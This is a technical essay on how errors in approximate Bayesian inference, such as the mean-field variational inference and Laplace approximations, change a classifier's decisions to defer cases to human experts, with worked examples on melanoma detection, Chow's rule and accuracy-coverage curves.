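# How Errors in Approximate Bayesian Inference Change Decisions to Defer to Humans

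## When a system should hand a case to a person

Deferral means passing a case to a human expert instead of acting on a machine-learning model's prediction. On large online platforms, for example, an algorithm filters out material that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to a person, and the coverage is the share that the model handles.

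To choose its cases well, such a system needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong on each one. Approximate Bayesian inference is a common way to get this estimate. It averages over many versions of a model that all fit the training data, and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. Exact averaging takes too much computation for modern networks, so practitioners use approximations that take less. Errors in these approximations can change how many cases reach a person and which ones.

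*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor, who then runs further tests. Even though the model is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma, a patient who might have it may be better off with the model's uncertain answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form of the disease.

### A fixed price for asking

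The classical rule leaves the doctor's skill out of account and charges the same price for every case passed on. C. K. Chow analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and it bears his name. The rule rests on the conditional risk of a case x, which is the loss to expect if the model answers:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, h(x)), summed over the possible labels y.

Here h(x) is the model's answer, p(y | x) is the probability that the true label is y, and ℓ is the loss from giving that answer when y is true. Chow's rule is to defer when r(x) exceeds c, the fixed loss from deferring. Each case adds r(x) to the total expected loss if the model answers and c if it defers, so choosing the smaller of the two for every case minimizes the total.

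If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, r(x) is one minus the probability of the most likely label. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two labels and c = 0.2. The model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. It gives the same answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so an error in the probability does harm only if it moves a case across a threshold.

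Many organisations cannot put a number on c. A clinic may know only how many patients its specialists can see in a week, or what error rate it will tolerate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule still has the same form. Minimising total loss, maximising coverage under a limit on error, and minimising error at a required coverage all lead to a threshold on r(x), with a random choice, if necessary, for cases exactly at the threshold. If c is known, the threshold equals c, and the risk estimates must be numerically accurate. If the organisation requires a certain coverage instead, it sets the threshold to let the system decide that share of cases, and only the order of the cases by risk matters.

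In selective prediction methods, the model predicts only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and the methods do not model who handles the remaining cases.

### Comparing the model with the person

Learning to defer (L2D) brings the expert in. The best rule, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state it for the case where every mistake costs the same, is to defer when

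max p(y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where M is the expert's answer and Y the true label. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right on a case that looks like x. The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the result of a further test. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give the version for several experts, in which the model competes with the best of them; they also show that popular ways of training both sides together can distort the probabilities.

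If the expert is right with the same probability a on every case, the L2D rule defers when the model's top probability is at or below a. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − a, apart from ties. Setting c = 0.2 therefore describes an expert who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case and charges no fee. Madras and colleagues proved the general version, for any decision-maker whose loss is constant. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) combines the expert's expected loss and fee in one rule: defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, where c is now only the fee for calling the expert.

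Chow's rule and the L2D rule can disagree in either direction, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose the model is 75% sure about a possible non-pigmented melanoma, and the doctor is right on only 65% of such patients. Chow's rule at c = 0.2 sends the patient to the doctor, but the L2D rule leaves the case with the model. For a different disease, the model may be 85% sure and the doctor right 95% of the time. Chow's rule then leaves the case with the model, but the L2D rule sends it to the doctor.

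Both rules assume that the probabilities are correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) examined what happens to Chow's rule when the probabilities are wrong. In their example, two classes have bell-shaped distributions, and where these overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. The model then keeps cases of the first class that it should pass to a person, and passes on cases of the second that it could handle. Raising the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so no single threshold selects the right cases to pass on, but using a separate threshold for each class does.

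The same authors tested a separate threshold for each of five kinds of land cover in remote-sensing images of English farmland, and accuracy rose at every deferral rate up to 20%. However, they tuned the thresholds on the test pixels, and five thresholds can fit chance patterns more easily than one, so the size of the gain is doubtful. The two-class argument does not depend on this gain.

### Where the probabilities come from

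A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each. The Bayesian approach, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey in detail, keeps many settings in play. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior p(w | D), the distribution over weight settings w that remain plausible. The prediction averages over them:

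p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This average is the posterior predictive. Suppose three equally plausible networks put the probability of melanoma at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30. The posterior predictive is 0.70, and at c = 0.2 the system hands the case to a doctor, although it would have kept the case using either of the first two networks alone. An approximation that missed the third network would give 0.90, and the system would keep the case.

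The uncertainty in such a prediction has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the expected error that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and it shrinks as the posterior narrows. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. This matters for deferral because a doctor can sometimes resolve uncertainty that is aleatoric for the model. For example, two patients may look identical in the model's data but differ clearly in the doctor's further tests. More data of the same kind would not help the model tell them apart.

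Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of the data averaged over every possible setting of the weights. For a network with a million weights, this average is a million-dimensional integral with no formula. Trying just two values per weight would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 evaluations. The posterior also has many peaks, separated by regions of weights that fit the data badly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, draws weight settings whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer, but few applications can use it because it requires so much computation. With large networks, HMC is mainly used to produce a reference posterior, which stands in for the exact one when evaluating methods that need less computation. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, long HMC runs confirm that these methods often differ substantially from the reference posterior.

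Four cheap methods are in wide use:

- Mean-field variational inference picks a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to lie as close to the posterior as it can.
- The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, with a width that follows from the curvature of the training loss at that point.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of the network at prediction time, as in training, and treats the outputs of repeated passes as posterior samples.
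- A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions.

### Two scores that systems threshold

Each of these methods can supply a set of sampled predictions for a case, which a system must reduce to one number. It can average the samples and measure total uncertainty by the average's top probability or its entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Or it can measure how much the samples differ, using their variance or the mutual information between the label and the weights, both of which capture only epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average equals the average entropy of the samples plus the mutual information.

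Three invented lesions show the difference. Entropies are in bits, so that 1 is the maximum for two labels.

| Lesion | Sampled probabilities of melanoma | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of samples | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | half 0.65, half 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

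A threshold on total uncertainty defers all three lesions. Chow's rule does too, because the model's answer has an even chance of being wrong in each case. A threshold on mutual information might defer only B, leaving the model to guess on the other two. Lesion A should go to the doctor if further tests would settle the diagnosis, but deferring it gains nothing if the doctor would also be guessing. Gillis and Trappenberg report that mutual information can stay low when the samples disagree but each is vague. This happens with lesion C, even though its samples favour opposite diagnoses.

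### Spread and calibration are different things

Writers often confuse two standards for judging an uncertainty estimate. The first compares the approximation with the reference posterior for the same model, prior and data. The approximation is under-dispersed if it has less spread than the reference and over-dispersed if it has more. The second compares stated probabilities with outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the cases to which it assigns an 80% chance of being right. It is overconfident if it is right less often and underconfident if it is right more often.

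An accurate posterior and calibrated probabilities do not guarantee each other. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, the exact posterior concentrates on one line as the data increase. Its spread is correct by definition, but it is overconfident wherever the curve departs from that line. A posterior that is far too narrow can still give calibrated probabilities after a correction such as temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data. This corrects the probabilities on familiar cases but does not widen the spread across weight settings. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a network corrected in this way can still be confidently wrong when the incoming data change.

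Calibration alone is also too weak a test for deferral. A model that is right on 80% of patients and assigns each a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which patients to send to the doctor.

### Reading an accuracy-coverage curve

The accuracy-coverage curve is the usual way to show how well a confidence score selects which cases to keep. It plots the model's accuracy on the most confident share c of cases against c, which here means coverage, not cost. At the right-hand end, the model keeps every case, so the curve shows its ordinary accuracy. As c falls, the least confident cases drop out, and accuracy rises if the score is useful. Some authors plot the deferral rate instead, which flips the curve left to right. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes such a curve, with the cost of rejection varying along it.

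Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage c, the share of cases it accepts, with that of a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a model with 90% accuracy overall, the perfect curve stays at 100% up to a coverage of 0.9 and then falls as 0.9/c, to 94.7% at a coverage of 0.95. No real score reaches this curve when outcomes are partly random. Some of the shortfall comes from that randomness, and some from the model's limits. A better score could recover the part called ranking error, which is the average chance of being right among the share c of cases most likely to be right, minus the average among the share the score selected. If the best half of cases averages 97% and the selected half 94%, the ranking error at that coverage is three points.

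Rescaling the confidence hardly helps here. With two labels, temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the curve does not change. With more labels, it can reorder some cases, but Rabanser and Papernot found in their experiments that it improved calibration but not the ranking.

The curve also leaves out what happens to the deferred cases, which matters because people can get them wrong too. Mozannar and Sontag report that a simulated average annotator was right on 95.2% of a set of photographs with fifty human labels each.

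| Method | Coverage | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy of model and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and deferral rule trained together | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence estimates for model and person | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The methods can be compared on the last column, where the joint method leads by 1.2 points, though it defers to the annotator more than twice as often. Their accuracies on kept cases cannot be compared directly, because the joint method kept far fewer photographs. The second method does about as well as the annotator alone and needs the annotator for only a fifth of the photographs. These figures imply that the annotator was right on roughly 93% of the photographs deferred by the joint method and 91% of those deferred by the second. Both are below the annotator's average, so the deferred photographs were harder for people too, and Chow's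 rule's assumption of a constant expert does not hold in these data.

The curve also doesn't determine where on it a system will operate. With a threshold of 0.2, the system hands over any case whose risk it estimates at 0.2 or more. If all the estimates are too low but in the right order, the curve is unchanged, but the system keeps cases it should hand over and so sits too far to the right on the curve. Lowering the threshold corrects this. If the estimates are in the wrong order, the curve itself is lower, and no threshold will raise it.

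## How a posterior of the wrong width changes the deferral rate

An approximate posterior that is too wide or too narrow distorts the model's estimated probability of being right, and so changes which cases the system defers. The effect is easiest to work out for a network that chooses between two labels, such as melanoma and no melanoma. The network computes a number called the logit, a, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Logits of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, respectively.

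Different plausible weight settings give the same patient different logits. The posterior over the weights therefore gives each patient a distribution over logits, with mean μ and variance v. A posterior that is too narrow usually makes v too small, and one that is too wide usually makes v too large.

### From the variance of the logit to a probability

If the posterior over the last layer's weights is Gaussian and the other weights are fixed, the logit is Gaussian too, because it is a weighted sum of those weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, extend this to all the layers by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their mean. The predictive probability is then the average of the sigmoid over a bell curve:

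p = ∫ σ(a) N(a | μ, v) da.

This integral has no exact formula. The usual way round the problem, which Kristiadi and colleagues trace to work from the early 1990s, is to replace the sigmoid with a similar curve that does have one. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Like the sigmoid, Φ is S-shaped. The slope of Φ(λa) at a = 0 is λ/√(2π), and the slope of σ(a) there is 1/4. The two agree if λ = √(π/8), or about 0.63.
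2. Average Φ(λa) over the bell curve. Φ(λa) is the chance that a standard normal variable Z is below λa, or in other words that Z − λa is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −λμ and variance 1 + λ²v, so it is negative with probability Φ(λμ/√(1 + λ²v)).
3. Use the match from the first step again to turn Φ back into a sigmoid.

The result is

p ≈ σ(μ/k), where k = √(1 + πv/8).

The variance v thus divides the mean logit μ by k. If v is 0, k is 1 and the probability is σ(μ). As v grows, the probability moves towards 0.5.

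Because μ/k has the same sign as μ, the width never changes which of the two labels is more likely. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this and count it as a practical advantage, because adding a Gaussian posterior to a trained network cannot reduce its accuracy. The same result also means that measuring the model's accuracy on all cases will not reveal a posterior of the wrong width.

With more than two labels, networks normally use the softmax function, whose average over a Gaussian has no closed-form formula. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label, divide each label's mean logit by a factor k that grows with that logit's variance, and rescale the results to sum to one. They prove that the part of the error due to the sigmoid approximation does not grow with the number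 of labels. However, the label with the highest mean logit may not get the highest probability if its variance is also high, so the width of the posterior can change the model's answer as well as its confidence.

### How many cases the system defers

Suppose the expert is right with the same probability e on every case and charges no fee. The L2D rule defers when the model's top probability, σ(|μ|/k), is at or below e. Solving for μ gives the condition

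|μ| ≤ logit(e) · k, where logit(e) = ln(e/(1 − e)).

This applies if e is above 0.5. The model never defers to an expert who is right less than half the time, because its top probability is always at least 0.5.

For an expert who is right 80% of the time, logit(e) is 1.386. The table assumes that |μ| is uniform between 0 and 4 and that every case has the same variance.

| Variance v | Divisor k | System defers when \|μ\| is below | Deferral rate |
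|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.64 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.22 | 56% |
| 9 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 74% |

If the reference posterior has a variance of 4 and the approximation gives 1, the system defers 41% of cases when it should defer 56%. If the approximation gives 9, it defers 74%. The sigmoid approximation causes almost none of these differences. Numerical integration at the boundaries for v = 1, 4 and 9 gives probabilities of 0.798, 0.799 and 0.802, compared with the intended 0.800. Using exact boundaries would change each deferral rate by less than one percentage point.

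The deferral rates depend heavily on how the mean logits are distributed, and also on the expert's accuracy. If the mean logits were all close to 2, the system would keep every case at v = 1 and defer every case at v = 4. With a 95% accurate expert and |μ| again uniform between 0 and 4, the system defers 87% of cases at v = 1. It defers all of them at v = 4, because even the clearest case at that variance has a probability of only 0.92.

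Moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the width, since both move the boundary on |μ|. In the image-classification experiments of *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), small changes in the deferral threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump, even to 100%. For methods that learned when to defer, slight changes in the cost settings also changed the rate greatly.

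Practitioners can partly control the posterior's width. In the Laplace approximation, they often tune the prior variance after training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the model's confidence falls as this variance rises. If the variance is close to zero, the model is as confident as the original network. If it is very large, the model is underconfident even on cases that resemble its training data. Tuning the variance for another purpose, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs, therefore also changes how many cases the expert receives.

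### Rules that use the average and rules that use the variance

When deferring carries a fixed loss, the posterior's variance affects the decision to defer only by changing the average probability. Franc and Paplham (2025) state in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that the best rule for a Bayesian model in this case is Chow's rule applied to the posterior predictive. This rule uses only the average of the sampled probabilities, so two posteriors with the same average lead to the same decision even if their widths differ.

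The width of the logit distribution affects the average predicted probability because the sigmoid is curved. For example, a posterior that gives equal weight to logits of 0 and 4 has a mean logit of 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. The sigmoids of 0 and 4 are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Spreading the logits out lowers the average because moving the logit from 2 down to 0 reduces the probability by 0.38, while moving it up to 4 adds only 0.10.

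Some systems defer a case when its variance exceeds a threshold, and an error in width has a larger effect on their deferral rate. Suppose the logit variances in a set of cases are uniform between 0 and 9, and the system defers any case with a variance above 4.5, which is half of them. If an approximation quarters every variance, none exceeds 2.25 and the system defers nothing, while doubling every variance makes the system defer 75%. By contrast, the rule based on probability still defers 35% of cases in the earlier table when the variance is zero, because cases with a small mean logit remain uncertain.

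Franc and Paplham also propose a rule that defers only for epistemic uncertainty. Its score is the average, over the posterior, of each sampled model's top probability, minus the top probability of the averaged prediction. This is the accuracy that the model expects to lose by not knowing the true weights. For the three lesions of the previous section, the scores are:

- Lesion A, where all the samples are 0.50: 0.
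- Lesion B, where half are 0.95 and half are 0.05: 0.45.
- Lesion C, where half are 0.65 and half are 0.35: 0.15.

If the approximate posterior collapsed onto a single weight setting, every case would get a score of zero, and the system would defer none of them.

In simulations that fitted cubic curves to noisy data, averaged over 3,000 trials, this rule led to less regret on the kept cases than a rule using total uncertainty. Regret here means the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true curve. The advantage was negligible with small training sets, where epistemic uncertainty makes up most of the total. The lower regret is unsurprising, because the rule is designed to minimise it. The rule also ignores the doctor's skill, so it would never defer lesion A, even if the doctor could settle the diagnosis.

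### What a wrong deferral costs

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the cost of a wrong deferral. They study cascades, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one, but the algebra is the same if a person replaces the larger model. Let m(x) be the chance that the model is right on case x, e(x) the chance that the expert is right, and c the fee for asking. Define

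α(x) = m(x) − e(x) + c.

The best rule defers when α(x) is negative. Any other rule has a regret, or extra expected loss, of

E[ |α(x)| · 1(the rule disagrees with the best rule on x) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A disagreement therefore costs the difference between the two chances of being right, adjusted for the fee. If the rules disagree about a case on which model and expert are equally good, and there is no fee, nothing is lost.

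In the earlier example, suppose the true variance is 4 and the reference probabilities are correct. An approximation with v = 1 wrongly keeps the cases with |μ| between 1.64 and 2.22, which are 15% of all cases. The model's accuracy on these cases ranges from 74% to 80%, while the expert's is 80%. Keeping them lowers accuracy on these cases by an average of 3.1 percentage points, which adds about 0.5 mistakes per 100 cases overall. An approximation with v = 9 sends the expert 18 extra cases in every 100 and adds about 0.6 mistakes, because the model would have done slightly better on those cases.

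The expert's workload changes much more than the accuracy because the affected cases lie near the boundary, where the model and the expert are about equally good. Accuracy can change more if the size of the error differs from case to case. For example, two patients with μ = 2 and true variances of 1 and 9 have probabilities of 0.845 and 0.719. An approximation that gives both a variance of 1 also gives both a probability of 0.845, so the system keeps the second patient instead of deferring, which lowers the expected accuracy on that case by 8 percentage points.

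### Resetting the threshold to a target rate

An organisation that distrusts its model's probabilities can instead choose a deferral rate and set the threshold to match, using only the scores of recent cases, without labels. The actual rate will differ slightly from the chosen one because the sample is finite. Rabanser and Papernot put the error in coverage (the share of cases not deferred) on the order of √(q(1 − q)/n) for a target coverage q and n sample cases. At a coverage of 50%, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.6 points with 1,000.

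Adjusting the threshold can also correct which cases are deferred, depending on the kind of error. The correction is complete if every case has the same true variance and the same approximate variance. For example, if the approximate variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, the system can defer whenever the stated probability is below 0.868, where the correct rule would use 0.8. It then defers exactly the right 56% of cases, because the error doesn't change the order of the cases by |μ|. Dividing every logit by 1.36, the ratio of the two values of k, and keeping the threshold at 0.8 defers the same cases, so temperature scaling can fully correct this kind of error.

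The repair is also complete if the score is the logit variance and the approximation gets every variance wrong by the same factor. Quartering every variance, for example, leaves the cases in the same order, so the same half still has the largest variances. The repair may be incomplete if the score is the variance of the sampled probabilities. That variance cannot exceed 0.25, and this limit compresses large logit variances more than small ones, so multiplying all the logit variances by a constant can change the order of the cases.

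Multiplying every variance by the same factor can also change the order of the cases if the score is the probability. The table shows three cases before and after an approximation divides their variances by four.

| Case | μ | Reference variance | Probability | Quartered variance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.777 | 1 | 0.845 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.781 | 0.25 | 0.807 |
| C | 3 | 25 | 0.713 | 6.25 | 0.834 |

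A is riskier than B under the reference variances, but quartering the variances reverses their order. If the expert has time for only one of the two, using the approximation means sending B instead of A, and no threshold on the approximate probabilities can send A without also sending B. This mistake loses only 0.4 points because A and B are almost equally risky, but choosing B over C loses 6.8 points. The order changes because a narrower posterior restores more confidence to cases whose variance was large. Scaling all the variances by the same factor leaves the order almost unchanged if they are all very small, since k is then close to 1 throughout, or all very large, since k is then nearly proportional to √v.

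Errors that vary by input are more harmful. An approximation may have the right width for cases that resemble the training data but be far too narrow for unfamiliar ones. Suppose half the cases are familiar, with a true variance of 1, and half are unfamiliar, with a true variance of 9. In both halves, |μ| is uniform between 0 and 4, the expert is right 80% of the time, and the approximation assigns a variance of 1 to every case.

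| Rule | Familiar cases deferred | Unfamiliar cases deferred | All cases deferred | Extra mistakes per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior, threshold 0.8 | 41% | 74% | 57% | 0 |
| Approximation, threshold 0.8 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 0.9 |
| Approximation, threshold reset to defer 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0.5 |

Resetting the threshold gives the expert the right number of cases but removes less than half of the extra mistakes. The system now sends the expert too many familiar cases and too few unfamiliar ones. The two groups differ only in the variance that the approximation gets wrong, so the system cannot separate them.

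All these examples assume that the expert is equally good at every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the best trade-off when ranking them by the model's chance minus the expert's would produce the same order. This condition holds when the expert's accuracy is constant, but it may not hold for a specialist. If the expert is nearly perfect on one group of cases and guesses on the rest, a system that defers its least confident cases may send the expert many that the expert can only guess at. Correcting the width of the posterior would not solve this.

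### Ranking error and calibration

Once the system has set its threshold to the right deferral rate, the remaining damage is ranking error, the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong cases at a given coverage. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar cases, the system keeps 43% of cases after the reset and makes about 0.54 extra mistakes per 100 cases. Dividing the extra mistakes by the share of cases kept gives a ranking error of 1.3 percentage points. If the approximation gave every case the same variance, and that variance were either correct or wrong by the same amount for every case, the ranking error would be zero.

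Temperature scaling can change this error only by reordering cases, which requires at least three labels. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one case has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first case has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the second does, with 0.428 against 0.411. Rabanser and Papernot expect few such swaps, which require particular combinations of logits. Histogram binning, which gives every case within a range of scores the same confidence, can make the ranking worse because the system then chooses at random among the tied cases.

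They tested how much calibration helps in practice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks: a small one, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50. For each they compared four confidence scores, averaging over five training runs:

- the network's own top probability
- the same probability after temperature scaling
- the top probability after self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of doubtful training examples during training
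- the top probability of a deep ensemble of five networks

The results below are from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). The gap is the area between the accuracy-coverage curve and the perfect curve for a model of the same accuracy. The calibration error (CE) is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Lower is better for both.

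| Confidence score | Small network: gap | CE | ResNet-18: gap | CE | WideResNet-50: gap | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

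On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was about a quarter smaller. A team that chose between the two by calibration error alone would pick the one worse at selecting cases to defer.

The figures for temperature scaling are strong evidence that better calibration need not improve the selection of cases, because the method changes only the network's confidence and not its answers. The ensemble's advantage is harder to interpret because averaging five networks changes the answers as well as their ranking, and the gap also includes errors due to noisy labels and the limits of the model. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that these sources of error interact, so some of the ensemble's improvement may come from better predictions rather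 than a better ranking.

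## Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference treats every weight as independent of the others, so the distribution it fits is usually too narrow. The size of this error varies from case to case, so it can change the order in which a system defers cases.

### The objective

Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions q(w) for the member closest to the posterior p(w | D). The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

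KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w | D)] dw,

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The formula contains the posterior, which is too costly to compute. Keck (2020), in *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace*, sets out the standard way round this, which splits the log probability of the data into two parts:

ln p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first part lowers the second by the same amount. The first part can also be written without the posterior:

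ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) rewards q for fitting the data and penalises it for moving away from the prior. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, ln p(D).

The reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over q, so it heavily penalizes a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes one that misses a region where the posterior has plenty. The best q therefore tends to cover only part of the region where the posterior has substantial probability. The forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), penalizes such omissions heavily, but it requires averaging over the posterior, which the approximation is meant to avoid.

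In the mean-field version, q is usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, with mean m_i and variance s_i. Suppose the posterior is itself Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and let Λ be the inverse of Σ, called the precision matrix. Once the means agree, the divergence is

KL = ½ Σ_i (Λ_ii s_i − ln s_i) + constant.

The off-diagonal entries of Λ drop out because they multiply the covariances of q, which are zero. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives s_i = 1/Λ_ii, the variance that weight i would have if all the other weights were known exactly. The weight's actual variance, Σ_ii, also includes uncertainty from not knowing the other weights. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that s_i is never larger than Σ_ii, and that it is smaller for at least one weight whenever the posterior has correlations.

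### Two correlated weights

Suppose a model has two uncertain weights, each with posterior variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The diagonal entries of the precision matrix are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so the fitted variance of each weight is 1/5.26 = 0.19. The logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its variance under the reference posterior is x₁² + x₂² + 1.8x₁x₂. The table compares this variance with the logit's variance under three factorised Gaussians.

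| Distribution over the weights | Variance of each weight | Logit variance for input (1, 1) | Logit variance for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean-field, reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Factorised, with the reference entropy | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Factorised, with the reference variances | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If one weight is higher than its mean, the other probably is too. These deviations add up for the input (1, 1) and nearly cancel for (1, −1). Mean-field inference ignores this correlation, so its logit variance is a tenth of the correct value for the first input and almost twice the correct value for the second.

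The last two rows show what other objectives could achieve. Margossian and colleagues prove that if the true distribution has correlations, a factorised one can match at most one of the variances of the individual weights, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance, which for Gaussians fixes the entropy. Minimising the reverse KL divergence matches the precisions, and minimising the forward one matches the variances. Neither solves the deferral problem in this example, because any factorised distribution gives both inputs the same variance, s₁ + s₂. The minus sign in (1, −1) disappears when x₂ is squared.

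To see the effect on deferral, suppose half of the patients have the input (1, 1) and half have (1, −1). In both halves, other features with precisely known weights spread the absolute value of the mean logit evenly between 0 and 4. The expert is right 80% of the time, and the reference probabilities are correct.

| Rule | (1, 1) deferred | (1, −1) deferred | All deferred | Extra mistakes per 100 cases |
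|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior, threshold 0.8 | 55% | 36% | 45% | 0 |
| Mean-field, threshold 0.8 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 0.3 |
| Mean-field, threshold reset to defer 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.2 |

For two patients with a mean logit of 2, one from each half, the reference probabilities are 0.78 and 0.87, so the system should defer the first to the expert. Mean-field inference gives both patients a probability of 0.87, so the system decides both cases itself. Resetting the threshold restores the expert's workload but removes only about a third of the extra mistakes.

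The damage is greater if the system defers the cases with the highest variance. Under the reference posterior, it defers every (1, 1) patient before any (1, −1) patient, but under the mean-field posterior all these patients have the same variance. The system then chooses among them at random.

The shrinkage gets worse as the number of correlated weights grows. With ten weights of variance 1, each pair correlated at 0.9, an input of ten ones has a logit variance of 91, but mean-field inference gives 1.1. Some measures of fit would barely reflect this error. Margossian and colleagues note that when all pairs of weights have the same covariance, the share of the entropy that mean-field inference misses tends to zero as the number of weights grows.

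Using the ELBO to choose the prior can also introduce error. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, chose the prior standard deviation this way for a linear regression with 12 features. A full-covariance Gaussian recovered the correct value of 0.155, but a mean-field Gaussian led to 0.092. A prior that is too narrow makes the posterior even narrower.

### The gap between two groups of data

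A network is not linear in its weights, so the two-weight example does not settle how it behaves. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved what independent weights do to a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let r be a point on the straight line between two inputs p and q. If all the weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions, then

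Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

under either of two conditions:

- The line from p to q passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are.
- The line crosses, at a right angle, the plane on which one input feature is zero, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Their theorem for Monte Carlo dropout is stricter. If the network drops hidden units but not inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so on any line segment it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the network also drops inputs, they prove only that the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance in any set of points that surrounds it.

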